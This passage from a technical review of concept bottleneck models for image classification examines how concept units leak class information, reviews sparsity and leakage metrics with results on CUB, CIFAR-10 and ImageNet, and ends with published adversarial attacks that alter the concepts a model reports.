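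Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features along any direction. The bound decreases linearly with the number of concepts and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

For example, suppose a model has two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two random concepts, $c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $c_2 = 3z_1 - z_2$. Neither concept means anything, but the two equations can be solved for the features, giving $z_1 = (c_1 + 2c_2)/7$ and $z_2 = (3c_1 - c_2)/7$. If an ordinary classifier would have used the score $z_1 + z_2$, the head can compute the same score as $(4c_1 + c_2)/7$. With $d$ features and at least $d$ random concepts, such a solution exists with probability 1.

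With fewer concepts than features, the head can only use weight vectors that are linear combinations of the rows of $M$. These combinations form a $k$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional feature space. At best, the head reproduces the part of $w$ that lies in this subspace, and the error comes from the part outside it. Because the subspace is randomly oriented, it captures on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, leaving a share $1-k/d$ outside.

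This proof uses randomness only to make the rows of $M$ linearly independent. A trained bottleneck with at least $d$ linearly independent rows also preserves all the information in the features, whatever its units are called. The label-free model for ImageNet computes 4,505 concepts from 2,048 features, so a dense head could in principle reconstruct the features and classify from them, regardless of the concepts' names.

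### Random phrases in practice

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, tested something close to this with CLIP. They made each concept from one to five random words in an English word list, and used CLIP's match between each picture and each phrase as the concept value. The task was to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. A linear classifier using only the 512 features from their version of CLIP scored 94.6%.

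| Random phrases in the bottleneck | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 63.5% | 72.0% | 84.0% | 89.8% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 92.6% |

On ImageNet with 1,000 concepts, random phrases reached 72.82% accuracy. Two established methods of choosing sensible concepts reached 73.08% and 72.86%, and a classifier on the raw features reached 73.03%. With this many concepts, the choice of concepts made little difference to accuracy.

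The theorem guarantees that hidden information can get through a large bottleneck, but it does not guarantee that a small $k$ stops it. In the CIFAR-10 results, accuracy at 64 phrases is already within five points of the unrestricted classifier, even though the bound on the error has fallen by only an eighth. This is possible because the bound is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller. Class information probably lies in far fewer than 512 directions, and the model only has to rank the right class first, not reproduce every score.

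### From few concepts to few weights

Srivastava and colleagues concluded from their theorem that comparisons between models should limit the number of concepts, because a large $k$ lets meaningless concepts succeed. They do this by limiting NEC, the number of non-zero weights per class. A head restricted to five weights per class can combine only five rows of $M$ for each score. For five rows fixed in advance, with 512 dimensions, the bound falls by only about 1% from its starting value.

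There is evidence that a low concept count limits hidden information to some degree. When Wang and Paschke put an elastic-net penalty on a head with 60 random phrases, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 89% without a penalty to 84.5% at the weakest setting they tried and 38.8% at the strongest. They also built a model that predicts in stages, such as separating animals from vehicles and then choosing among the animals, with a separate short list of concepts for each decision. Its NEC on CIFAR-10 was about 7, compared with 57 for a flat model with the same 60 concepts. Replacing sensible concepts with random phrases lowered the flat model's accuracy by about 2 points and the staged model's by 15, so the names mattered more when the count was low. But the staged model with random phrases was still right 76.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

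The theorem does not carry over directly to NEC, because $k$ in the theorem is the vocabulary size, while NEC limits weights per class. The two are the same only for a dense head. With 200 bird species, an NEC of 5 allows 1,000 weights, enough to keep all 512 random units in use. Training can also select the five units that best identify a cardinal and a different five for a tanager, rather than using five rows fixed in advance.

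Alongside their trained models, Srivastava and colleagues tested an untrained random bottleneck at an NEC of 5.

| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | Random bottleneck | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |

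On CUB with ResNet-18, the random bottleneck beat the trained label-free model by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. Guessing would give 0.5% accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a limit of five concepts controls leakage because random concepts do much worse under it. Most of the table supports this conclusion, but the first row does not. In that row, the random bottleneck averaged 73.44% over six limits from 5 to 30, and its accuracy at the strictest limit was less than five points below that average.

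The image network probably explains the exception. This ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise the 200 species, so its features are likely to form a tight cluster for each one, and a few arbitrary measurements are enough to separate such clusters. CLIP learned from general pictures and text, and its features separate bird species less cleanly. But training on the task can't fully explain the exception, because the ResNet-50 in the table had also learned ImageNet's classes and its random bottleneck reached only 41%. ImageNet has five times as many classes, and they are harder to fit.

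An accuracy figure at a low NEC is therefore not very informative on its own. A score of 68% at an NEC of 5 would be a strong result for named concepts on ImageNet, but on CUB a designer can get that score with this network without training any concepts.

### When a concept is labelled only in its own class

VLG-CBM still beat the random bottleneck on CUB, using concepts that an object detector had located in the pictures. To test whether those concepts were responsible, De Santis and colleagues kept the same procedure but replaced every concept name with nonsense, made by putting "bird" in front of a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made the detector more likely to find something. With these names, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted network at an NCC of about 1.5. One or two concepts made up nearly all of a typical class score, so the explanations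 were nearly as short as possible even though the concept names were nonsense.

The cause is how VLG-CBM labels its training images. A language model first lists concepts for each species. The detector then checks for a concept only in pictures of species whose lists contain it, and every other picture is labeled "absent" without a check. Suppose "bird pizza" is only on the cardinal's list. When the detector searches cardinal pictures for it, it draws a box around the bird in many of them. The concept's label is now 1 for many cardinals and 0 for all other birds, so a unit that learns to predict the label learns to recognize cardinals, and the head needs only one weight to use that unit.

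The same happens with sensible names. If "short pointed beak" is on the lists of six species, its unit learns to recognise those six species, whether or not it learns anything about beaks. The detector could in principle reduce this problem by rejecting pictures where the beak isn't visible. Srivastava and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on CUB, and their results suggest that it rejects too little. At their lowest confidence cut-off, the detector found 99% of the concepts that people had marked, and about 72% of its detections were correct. Doubling the cut-off reduced the share found to 87% but left the share correct almost unchanged at 71%, so the detector's confidence evidently had little to do with whether the concept was present.

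De Santis and colleagues then removed the link to classes by having the detector look for every concept in every picture. Accuracy fell substantially for both sensible and random names, and it now depended on the number of concepts, as expected. In the original VLG-CBM, the number of concepts had hardly affected accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues report 75.79% at an NEC of 5 and an average of 75.82% over limits from 5 to 30. They present this stability as a strength, but if a model loses almost no accuracy when its explanation is cut from 30 concepts to 5, its units probably already encode the class.

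With the link removed, sensible names beat random ones only slightly, and only at low counts. The corrected model reached 69.12% on CUB at an NCC of 5, almost the same as the 68.91% that Srivastava and colleagues got from an untrained bottleneck. The two limits differ a little, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the concepts' meanings added little. One of the corrected model's explanations may show why. The model identified a great grey shrike mainly because the bird had no red shoulders, no stocky body and no "large black spider". The explanation is short and mostly true, but it would fit many other birds.

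M-CBM, De Santis and colleagues' own model, did better. Its real concepts clearly outperformed random names at an NCC of 3 to 5, but random names did about as well from an NCC of about 10 upwards.

Whether class-conditioned labelling counts as leakage depends on how one defines a concept's true label. If the true label is the annotation, a unit that matches it perfectly leaks nothing, because the annotation already contains the class. If the true label is whether the bird actually has a short pointed beak, the same unit leaks heavily, and a test that compares concept values with the annotations would not detect this leakage.

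### Two hundred species in one number

How low can the count go? A single unit is enough to separate any number of classes, at least on paper. Give each of the 200 bird species its own code, a value $a_r$ between 0 and 1, and suppose the concept predictor outputs the code of whatever species it sees. Let the head compute the score of species $r$ as

$$s_r = 2a_r c - a_r^2,$$

where $c$ is the unit's value. This is an ordinary linear head with weight $2a_r$ and bias $-a_r^2$. Since $s_r = c^2 - (c-a_r)^2$, and $c^2$ is the same for every species, the highest score goes to the species whose code is nearest to $c$.

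Suppose the unit is named "red breast" and the codes are evenly spaced, so that neighbouring ones differ by 1/199, or about 0.005. A cardinal might have the code 0.5025 and the next species 0.5075. A reader would see the explanation "red breast: 0.5025" for every cardinal and learn nothing about why the model chose that species. Yet each species uses one weight, except the one whose code is 0, which uses none, so the NEC is 0.995, lower than that of any model in the previous section.

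This model is also extremely fragile in concept space. A shift of slightly more than 0.0025 in the one unit moves its value past the midpoint between two codes and changes the predicted species. Having only one concept to change does not make the attack harder when such a small shift is enough. How easily an attacker could produce that shift by altering pixels depends on the concept predictor.

Training is very unlikely to produce such a model on CUB. When $c$ equals the cardinal's code, the cardinal's score exceeds its neighbour's by only 0.000025. To make the cardinal ten times as probable as its neighbour, training would have to multiply all the head's weights and biases by about 91,000. The elastic-net penalty discourages weights that large, and therefore this code, even though a low concept count does not rule it out. With four classes, the multiplier is only about 21. The knee X-ray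 models of Margeloiu and colleagues, which graded arthritis from 0 to 3, came close to such a code in practice, since one jointly trained unit predicted the grade almost as well as ten.

Rounding would destroy the one-unit code, because a single yes-or-no value can separate only two classes, but 21 units are enough for a code that survives rounding. There are 210 ways to choose two concepts out of 21, so each of the 200 species can have its own pair. Suppose the concept predictor sets the two units of the pair to 1 and the other 19 to 0, and each species has a weight of 1 on each of its two concepts. The right species then scores 2, and no other scores more than 1. This model is sparse in all three senses, with a vocabulary of 21, an NEC of 2 and two active units per image. Every concept value is 0 or 1, yet the 21 concepts could have any names.

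To change the predicted species, an attacker would now have to move two units by more than 0.5 each, about 200 times as far as in the one-unit model. The two models explain equally little, so resistance to attack in concept space is not evidence that the concepts match their names.

Something like the second code can arise when a model learns which concepts to activate. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, describe models that switch off most concepts for each image and learn which ones to keep from the class labels alone. This training does not reward a model for switching on a concept because it is present in the image. They find that such models can remain sparse and accurate while relying on concepts that are wrong for the image. Ordinary concept accuracy tends to miss this problem because most concepts are absent from most images, so a model that marks nearly all of them as absent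 is usually right.

### What a low count does limit

A low NEC or NCC keeps the head's arithmetic short enough for a person to check. But neither count measures how much information a concept value carries, which could be one bit or twenty.

The number of concepts limits information only if the information in each concept's value is also limited. If values are rounded to 0 or 1, $k$ concepts can form at most $2^k$ patterns, so a model needs at least eight concepts to tell 200 species apart. Even then, the limit depends on the vocabulary size rather than the NEC, because different classes can use different concepts.

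De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has this weakness. They use NCC to control leakage, but note that models trained on random words are still far more accurate than chance. Their experiments suggest a better use for the count, which is to fix it at a low value and compare accuracy with real names and with random words. If accuracy barely changes, it depends little on what the names mean. A large gap is encouraging, but it shows only that the named concepts carry more useful information than random words do, and they may still carry it for the wrong reasons.

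Checking that the concepts are predicted correctly does not rule out hidden information either. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), concept accuracy and the related F1 score are insensitive to leakage. Both depend only on which side of a cut-off each value falls, and the hidden information can lie entirely in the value's distance from the cut-off. In the parity example, a predictor that always answers "no" to "is a 3" and "is a 4" has perfect concept accuracy.

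## Tests of whether concepts mean what their names say

Suppose a model must decide whether a bird is "ornamented", meaning that it has a red breast, a crest or both. The unit named "red breast" outputs 0.9 for birds with a red breast, 0.4 for birds with only a crest and 0.1 for birds with neither. With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit identifies red breasts correctly every time. But the head can also classify every bird from this unit alone, because all birds that score above 0.25 are ornamented. Its explanation for a bird with only a crest would then be "red breast: 0.4".

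This model has perfect concept accuracy, perfect class accuracy and a single weight, so measuring accuracy or counting concepts doesn't reveal that a concept fails to match its name, though other tests can.

### Measuring the leaked information

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines a concepts-task leakage score (CTL), which turns the formal definition of task leakage into a number. For concept $i$ and class $y$, it is

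$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted value, $c_i$ is the true label and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. If half of all birds have red breasts, and half have crests independently of that, the true label for "red breast" removes 38% of the uncertainty about whether a bird is ornamented. The unit's value removes all of it, so its CTL is 0.62. A model's score is the average over its concepts. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true ones do.

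To validate the scores, the paper compares them with the accuracy that models lose when true concept values replace predicted ones. Across eight datasets, this loss had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with CTL, and of −0.06 to 0.82 with an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS). OIS uses small networks to predict each concept from the units of the others. It also gives clearly positive scores to models with rounded values and independent training, which cannot leak under the paper's definition.

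The effect of sparsity on CTL depends on what is sparse. Shortening the vocabulary increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, as it had in Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept task. Penalising the head's weights has no effect on CTL under sequential training, because the concept predictor is fully trained before the head is. The effect under joint training is less certain. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons when a linear head had to learn a class that depended non-linearly on the concepts. A head with only five weights per class is even more limited, so joint training might encode even more class information in the concept values, but the paper does not test this.

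An average over single concepts can miss information that several concepts carry jointly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, therefore measure $I(y;\hat c\mid c)$, the information that all the predicted concept values add about the target $y$ once the true concept labels are known. They train one classifier to predict $y$ from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the true labels and predicted values together, then compare their errors. Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. This is weak evidence about real models because they constructed most of their "predicted" concepts from a formula instead of training a model, and they suggest that a small bottleneck may also make the estimate less accurate.

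Decision trees can show where a leak occurs. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) first grows a tree on the true yes-or-no concept labels. The tree sorts images into groups, and the images in each group share the same true labels for the concepts used to form it. If the decimal values predicted for those concepts can still split a group by class, the split must use information that the labels lack.

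One group contained both red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. The model's probability for "solid breast pattern" separated them, with red-bellied woodpeckers mostly below 70%. Across CUB, total leakage fell as Ragkousis and Parbhoo added more concepts. The woodpecker split may reflect a visible difference between the birds rather than a fault in the model. CUB's species-wide labels for this concept are the same for both birds, but one may look less solid in photographs. The probability would then be reasonable evidence about the breast that the labels omit.

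A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard CBM and 0.002 for an energy-based variant. The variant scores low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept values contain little extra information, but they do not explain its decisions.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test that avoids this problem. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they are unrelated to the image or class, and retrains the model. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A model that gets its accuracy through a bypass would still score above 10%, and so fail the test.

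### Why the same design passes on birds and fails on faces

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a test called LEAK, which ranks concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest, which should be the least useful. It trains one simple classifier on the true labels of the first concept and another on its predicted values, then does the same for the first two concepts, and so on through the list. If the classifier trained on predicted values does better, those values must contain information about the class that the true labels lack. LEAK averages these advantages, counting any disadvantage as zero, and rescales the result so that the maximum is 1.

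| LEAK score (lower is better) | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, no penalty on weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM, sparse head | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| VLG-CBM, sparse head | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. Shapes3D contains pictures of computer-drawn objects, and the task is to say whether a picture includes a red pill shape.

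VLG-CBM's score of 0.02 on CUB does not show that its bird concepts are sound. Opsahl and Antun found that CUB's concept labels identify the species perfectly, so once enough of them are included, predicted concept values cannot identify it any better. A leak is also harder to detect on CUB because a simple classifier has to distinguish 200 species from a few numbers, whereas on CelebA one leaky unit only has to reveal which of two answers is correct. VLG-CBM's score on Shapes3D is low for a different reason. Its class predictions there were almost random, so its units contained little useful information of any kind.

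On CelebA, the object detector that labelled VLG-CBM's training images agreed poorly with the human labels, with an average precision of 56% and recall of 54%. The model still predicted gender with an F1 score of 0.98. Its units had evidently learned more about gender than about the attributes they were named after.

The table shows no evidence that a sparse head prevents this. On CelebA, both models with sparse heads scored worse than the one without a weight penalty, but their concept labels also came from other models instead of people, so sparsity may not be the cause. LEAK tests only the concept values, so deleting weights from a finished model's head would not change its score.

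### Limiting the information in each value

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training is flawed because it requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. In principle, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

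Their remedy limits the information in each unit instead of the number of units. For a yes-or-no concept, it sets a target $t_j$ of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training then adds a penalty proportional to

$$\tfrac12\,(z_j-t_j)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's value before the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If two species both have red breasts, the penalty pushes their values towards the same number, and the noise hides small differences that remain. The one-unit code for 200 species in the previous section would not survive this. Two hundred codes between −3 and 3 would be only 0.03 apart.

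Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left some relevant facts off the concept list, then measured how much more the model's concept values revealed about those facts than the true concept labels did. The table compares a standard CBM with one trained under their strongest penalty.

| | Hidden facts revealed, standard | Hidden facts revealed, penalised | Class accuracy, standard | Class accuracy, penalised |
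|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the listed concepts give little information about the shape the model has to predict. The standard model was almost always right anyway, but most of that accuracy disappeared when the penalty removed the leak. The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it removed only about a twentieth of the leaked information and lowered accuracy by three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the leaked information remains difficult on highly varied images.

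*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalises the information that all the concepts together contain about the image and rewards information about the class. On CUB, this raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model from 70.8% to 72.6% and lowered its OIS. The paper also measures OIS after removing half of the concepts, either a random half or the half most useful for predicting the class.

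| OIS on CUB (lower is better) | All concepts | Random half removed | Most useful half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, decimal values | 4.69 | 12.97 | 16.29 |
| The same with the penalty | 2.00 | 11.03 | 13.23 |
| Independent training, rounded values | 3.77 | 12.31 | 14.27 |
| The same with the penalty | 3.69 | 12.60 | 14.00 |

The penalty more than halved the score of the jointly trained model with all its concepts, but removing concepts had a much larger effect. The penalised model with half its concepts scored far worse than the unpenalised model with all of them. This fits the other evidence that using fewer concepts increases leakage.

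The model with rounded values and independent training scored 3.77 on OIS, close to the ordinary joint model's 4.69, even though it should leak almost nothing. This weakness of OIS, described earlier, makes the fall from 4.69 to 2.00 hard to interpret. Galliamov and colleagues also found that some ordinary CBMs kept less information about the image than their penalised versions did. The penalty seems to help, but perhaps not in the way it was designed to.

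### Checking concepts against labels

Concept accuracy can detect units that fail to predict their concepts at all, but not the leak in the "ornamented" example. De Santis and colleagues tested for this failure with ROC-AUC, the probability that a unit gives a higher value to a random image with its concept than to a random image without it, which is 50% for guessing.

| Average ROC-AUC over concepts | CUB | ISIC | ImageNet |
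|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM variant | 62.03% | 73.37% | not run |
| M-CBM | 90.04% | 80.57% | 88.90% |

M-CBM and the VLG-CBM variant both use sparse heads, and their accuracy on CUB at an NCC of 5 differed by only about five points. Yet the VLG-CBM variant was not much better than chance at predicting its own concepts. The worst tenth of its bird concepts averaged 45.6%, slightly below chance, compared with 79.1% for M-CBM. Both models can give equally short explanations, but users would have much less reason to believe those from the VLG-CBM variant.

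The gap in concept quality is probably smaller than these figures indicate. Each model had its own concepts and machine-made labels. A unit in the VLG-CBM variant may score badly because the object detector mislabelled the test images. M-CBM's test may also have been easier. De Santis and colleagues chose which images to label by how strongly they activated the sparse autoencoder unit behind the concept, so many were clear examples. They acknowledge that a high score shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable, not that the model learned the concept as intended.

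### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention tests whether the head uses a concept according to its name. In the "ornamented" example, a bird with a crest but no red breast has a value of 0.4 for "red breast", so the model correctly calls it ornamented. When an expert corrects this value to 0, the model wrongly changes its answer to "not ornamented".

Researchers run this test at scale by replacing predicted concept values with true ones, a few concepts at a time, and plotting accuracy against the number replaced. If the head takes raw scores instead of probabilities, they cannot enter a probability of 1, because it corresponds to an infinite score. Koh and colleagues instead used a value near the top of each unit's normal range for "yes" and one near the bottom for "no".

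*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compares two models on Shapes3D that both had perfect concept accuracy and perfect class accuracy. When all concepts were set to their true values, one model kept its perfect class accuracy, while the other, trained with a tenth of the weight on concept errors, fell to about 33%. On photographs, Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase a standard CBM's error, while models trained with their penalty generally improved. Galliamov and colleagues found that as concepts were corrected, accuracy dipped partway through in jointly trained models but rose steadily in penalised ones.

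*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* describes a hypothetical system that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the tumour grade value. A doctor who corrects the grade would then erase that information and could change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

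If correct edits reduce accuracy, the model leaks, but a model can also leak when correct edits improve accuracy. Concept embedding models, for example, compute two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an expert's correction selects one of them. Some of these models are trained with corrections, and on CUB they put more information about the class into whichever list was correct. A correction can then improve accuracy because the selected list identifies the species, and the concept itself may contribute little.

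Weight sparsity leaves the expert fewer concepts to check and correct, but each one may have more influence on the prediction, including through any extra information it leaks. None of these experiments varied the number of weights while keeping the concept predictor fixed, so they do not show whether a sparse head makes corrections more reliable.

### Looking at the right part of the image

A unit named "hooked beak" should depend on the beak. A saliency map tests this by estimating how strongly each pixel affects the unit's value. If the map is brightest on the wings or the background, the unit probably depends instead on something that tends to appear with hooked beaks. Another test is to cover the beak and see whether the value changes.

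Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for models trained in all three ways. According to Galliamov and colleagues' summary, the concepts often did not correspond to meaningful image features under any of the training schemes. Independent training keeps the class labels from influencing the concepts, so this influence cannot be the only cause. Another likely cause is that CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. When a bird's beak is hidden, a unit can match the beak label only by using other parts of the bird.

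VLG-CBM can optionally add cut-outs of the regions where the detector found each concept to the training images, so that the unit has to recognise the concept without its surroundings. Penalising the head can remove a badly located concept from a class, but it cannot change which pixels the concept depends on. Saliency maps are imperfect evidence of that dependence because they only approximate what a network does.

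### A test with gender

A model that leaks may reveal facts its designers wanted to exclude. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, trained a version of the label-free CBM to identify which of 200 actions, such as frying and pedalling, people were performing in about 20,800 photographs. Most of the concepts were objects and places, which should have hidden irrelevant details such as a person's face.

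One study measured bias amplification, which compares how well someone could guess a person's gender from the predicted action and from the true one. For a fair comparison, it first added random errors to the true action labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions.

| | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without concepts | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| CBM with sparse weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
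| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| CBM with top-k filter and adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The top-k filter applies the top-k rule described earlier to the concept values, so it produces activation sparsity. It was more accurate than penalising the weights and slightly fairer, with bias 0.35 points lower. Adversarial training reduced bias much more, but unlike the filter, it requires gender labels. It trains a second network to predict gender from the model's output, and trains the model to make that prediction harder.

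The filter's advantage looked greater with few concepts. At $k=30$, the filter reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with about 12% for a weight-sparse model that used an average of 31 concepts. But Tong and colleagues trained the sparse weights with ordinary gradient descent instead of GLM-SAGA, so the comparison may understate what weight sparsity can do. The filter's results in the table probably did not come with short explanations. Tong and colleagues say that at $k=1{,}000$, about half of their original list, the filter's accuracy approached that of the classifier without concepts.

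They also tried removing gendered concepts. They had a language model rate how gendered each concept was, deleted the 46 with the highest ratings, and retrained the head. To their surprise, the model became no fairer. They suspect that the new weights recovered gender from the remaining concepts. When they trained a model to predict gender from the full list, its top concepts included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal", so the names on a list are apparently a poor guide to the information it contains. Setting the 46 concepts to zero in the original model, without retraining, reduced bias by only 0.3 points.

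### How many concepts people can use

People also struggle with long explanations. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested people with explanations of different lengths and put the practical limit at about 32 concepts. Many CBMs have hundreds or thousands. Their heads may use far fewer for each class, but anyone checking the whole model must still go through the full vocabulary.

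Shorter explanations seem to help people predict what a model will do. They did in Wong and colleagues' experiment with crowdworkers, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found a similar benefit with models that predicted apartment prices from two or eight features. People predicted the model's output best when the model used two features and they could see how it combined them.

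But this did not make them better at deciding when to follow the model. People who could see its workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who could not, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This happened even though apartment features such as the number of bathrooms have clear meanings. A user has even less chance of spotting an error if a concept value contains hidden information.

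### Why a short explanation is necessary but not sufficient

The best argument for sparsity is that people cannot check an explanation they cannot read in full, and a long explanation may be misleading when shortened. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a model correctly predicted "frying" for a photograph of someone frying food, and its leading concepts were sensible ones such as a stove, a kitchen and an oven. But 332 concepts contributed to the score, and keeping only the top 25 changed the prediction to "cooking". The other 307 were individually minor and mostly hard to interpret, but together they contributed about as much as the top eight.

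A short explanation lets a reader find a specific mistake. One of De Santis and colleagues' models, at an NCC of 5, misdiagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma. The explanation listed "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as a main reason, and setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist could have checked the photograph and seen that the nests were not there. If the prediction had depended on several hundred small contributions, there might have been no single error to find.

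There is also a theoretical argument that short lists make meaningless concepts less useful. If an ordinary CBM needs a number of random concepts proportional to $d$, the number of image features, to keep the classes separable, the staged model of Wang and Paschke needs a number proportional to $md$, where $m$ is the number of separate decisions it makes. But this argument applies only to perfect separation, and their staged model still performed far better than chance with random phrases.

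These arguments imply that a short explanation is close to necessary for a person to check a decision. It is not sufficient, because counting the weights in the head doesn't show what a concept means, which depends on the concept predictor. In the "ornamented" model, the head has one weight and the explanation has one line. Someone could replace the leaky unit with one that responds only to red breasts without changing the head's weight or the number of weights. The explanation would then be accurate, but the model would misclassify every bird that has only a crest. To fix that, the designer would have to add "crest" to the list of concepts, which would make the explanation longer.

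## Attacks that change the concepts a model reports

A unit that responds only to red breasts can still give a false reading if someone alters the photograph. In 2022, Sinha and colleagues published what they call the first systematic study of such attacks on CBMs, and later researchers treat it as the starting point. As in the earlier X-ray example, their attacker makes the model's concept predictions wrong but leaves its predicted class unchanged.

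### How the attack works

The attacker searches for a change $\delta$ to the pixels of an image $x$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ D\big(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{while the predicted class stays the same.}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change, and $D$ counts the concepts the model reports differently after the attack. The cut-off for reporting a concept is usually 0.5. Sinha and colleagues name three kinds of attack. Erasure removes a concept, introduction adds new ones, and confounding does both to as many concepts as possible.

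Counting concepts gives the search nothing to follow, because a slight change to a pixel almost never moves a value across the cut-off. The attack therefore works on the decimal values. Let $s_y$ be the score of the class the model originally predicted, $E$ the concepts to erase and $I$ the concepts to introduce. In outline, the attacker tries to increase

$$\alpha\,s_y(x+\delta)\;-\;\beta\sum_{j\in E}g_j(x+\delta)\;+\;\gamma\sum_{j\in I}g_j(x+\delta),$$

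where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each part. At each step, the attack works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase this total, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in the better direction. It stops when the class changes, when the change reaches the limit $\epsilon$, or after a set number of steps.

Some concepts are harder than others to change without changing the predicted class. In the toy model from the first section, the cardinal leads the tanager by 3.0. Lowering "crested head" from 0.8 to 0.49 erases that concept and reduces the lead by 1.55. Raising "black wings" from 0.1 to 0.51 introduces that concept and reduces the lead by 2.05. Either change alone leaves the cardinal ahead, but together they reduce the lead by 3.6, which changes the prediction to tanager.

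### How often it succeeded

Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images from each of three datasets, skipping any that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted badly. The datasets were CUB, a set of knee X-rays with ten concepts, and ConceptMNIST, which contains handwritten digits with twelve concepts. Ten of the ConceptMNIST concepts identify the digit, such as "is a 7", and the other two indicate whether it has curved lines and whether it has straight lines. The X-ray concepts are severity scores, so erasing one means moving its score by more than 2.

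| Share of targeted concepts erased | Digits | Birds (CUB) | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential training | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Two-phase training | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Two-phase, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An ordinary attack that ignored the concept values erased at most 4% of them in the jointly trained models.

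Most digits have only two concepts present, such as "is a 7" and "straight line". If the attack could never erase the concept that names the digit, its success rate could not go much above 55%. It reached 67% against the joint model, so the model must sometimes have classified a picture as, say, a 7 while marking "is a 7" as absent. This can happen if the value for "is a 7" falls to 0.49 while the values for the other digits stay near zero.

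On birds, the introduction attack increased the number of reported concepts by about a third while more than 90% of the original ones stayed, so a list of 30 concepts would gain about ten false ones. To measure confounding, Sinha and colleagues divided the number of concepts that appear in both the old and new lists by the number that appear in either. On birds, this overlap was 0.23 for sequential training and 0.20 for joint training. At 0.20, two lists of 30 concepts share only ten.

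These rates depend heavily on the pixel limit. For birds it was 0.2, and doubling it raised the erasure rate against the joint model from 65% to 99%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's formula, 0.2 is a fifth of the range, which is large for a change meant to go unnoticed. The limits for digits and X-rays were 30 and 10, evidently on other scales, so comparing success rates between datasets means little.

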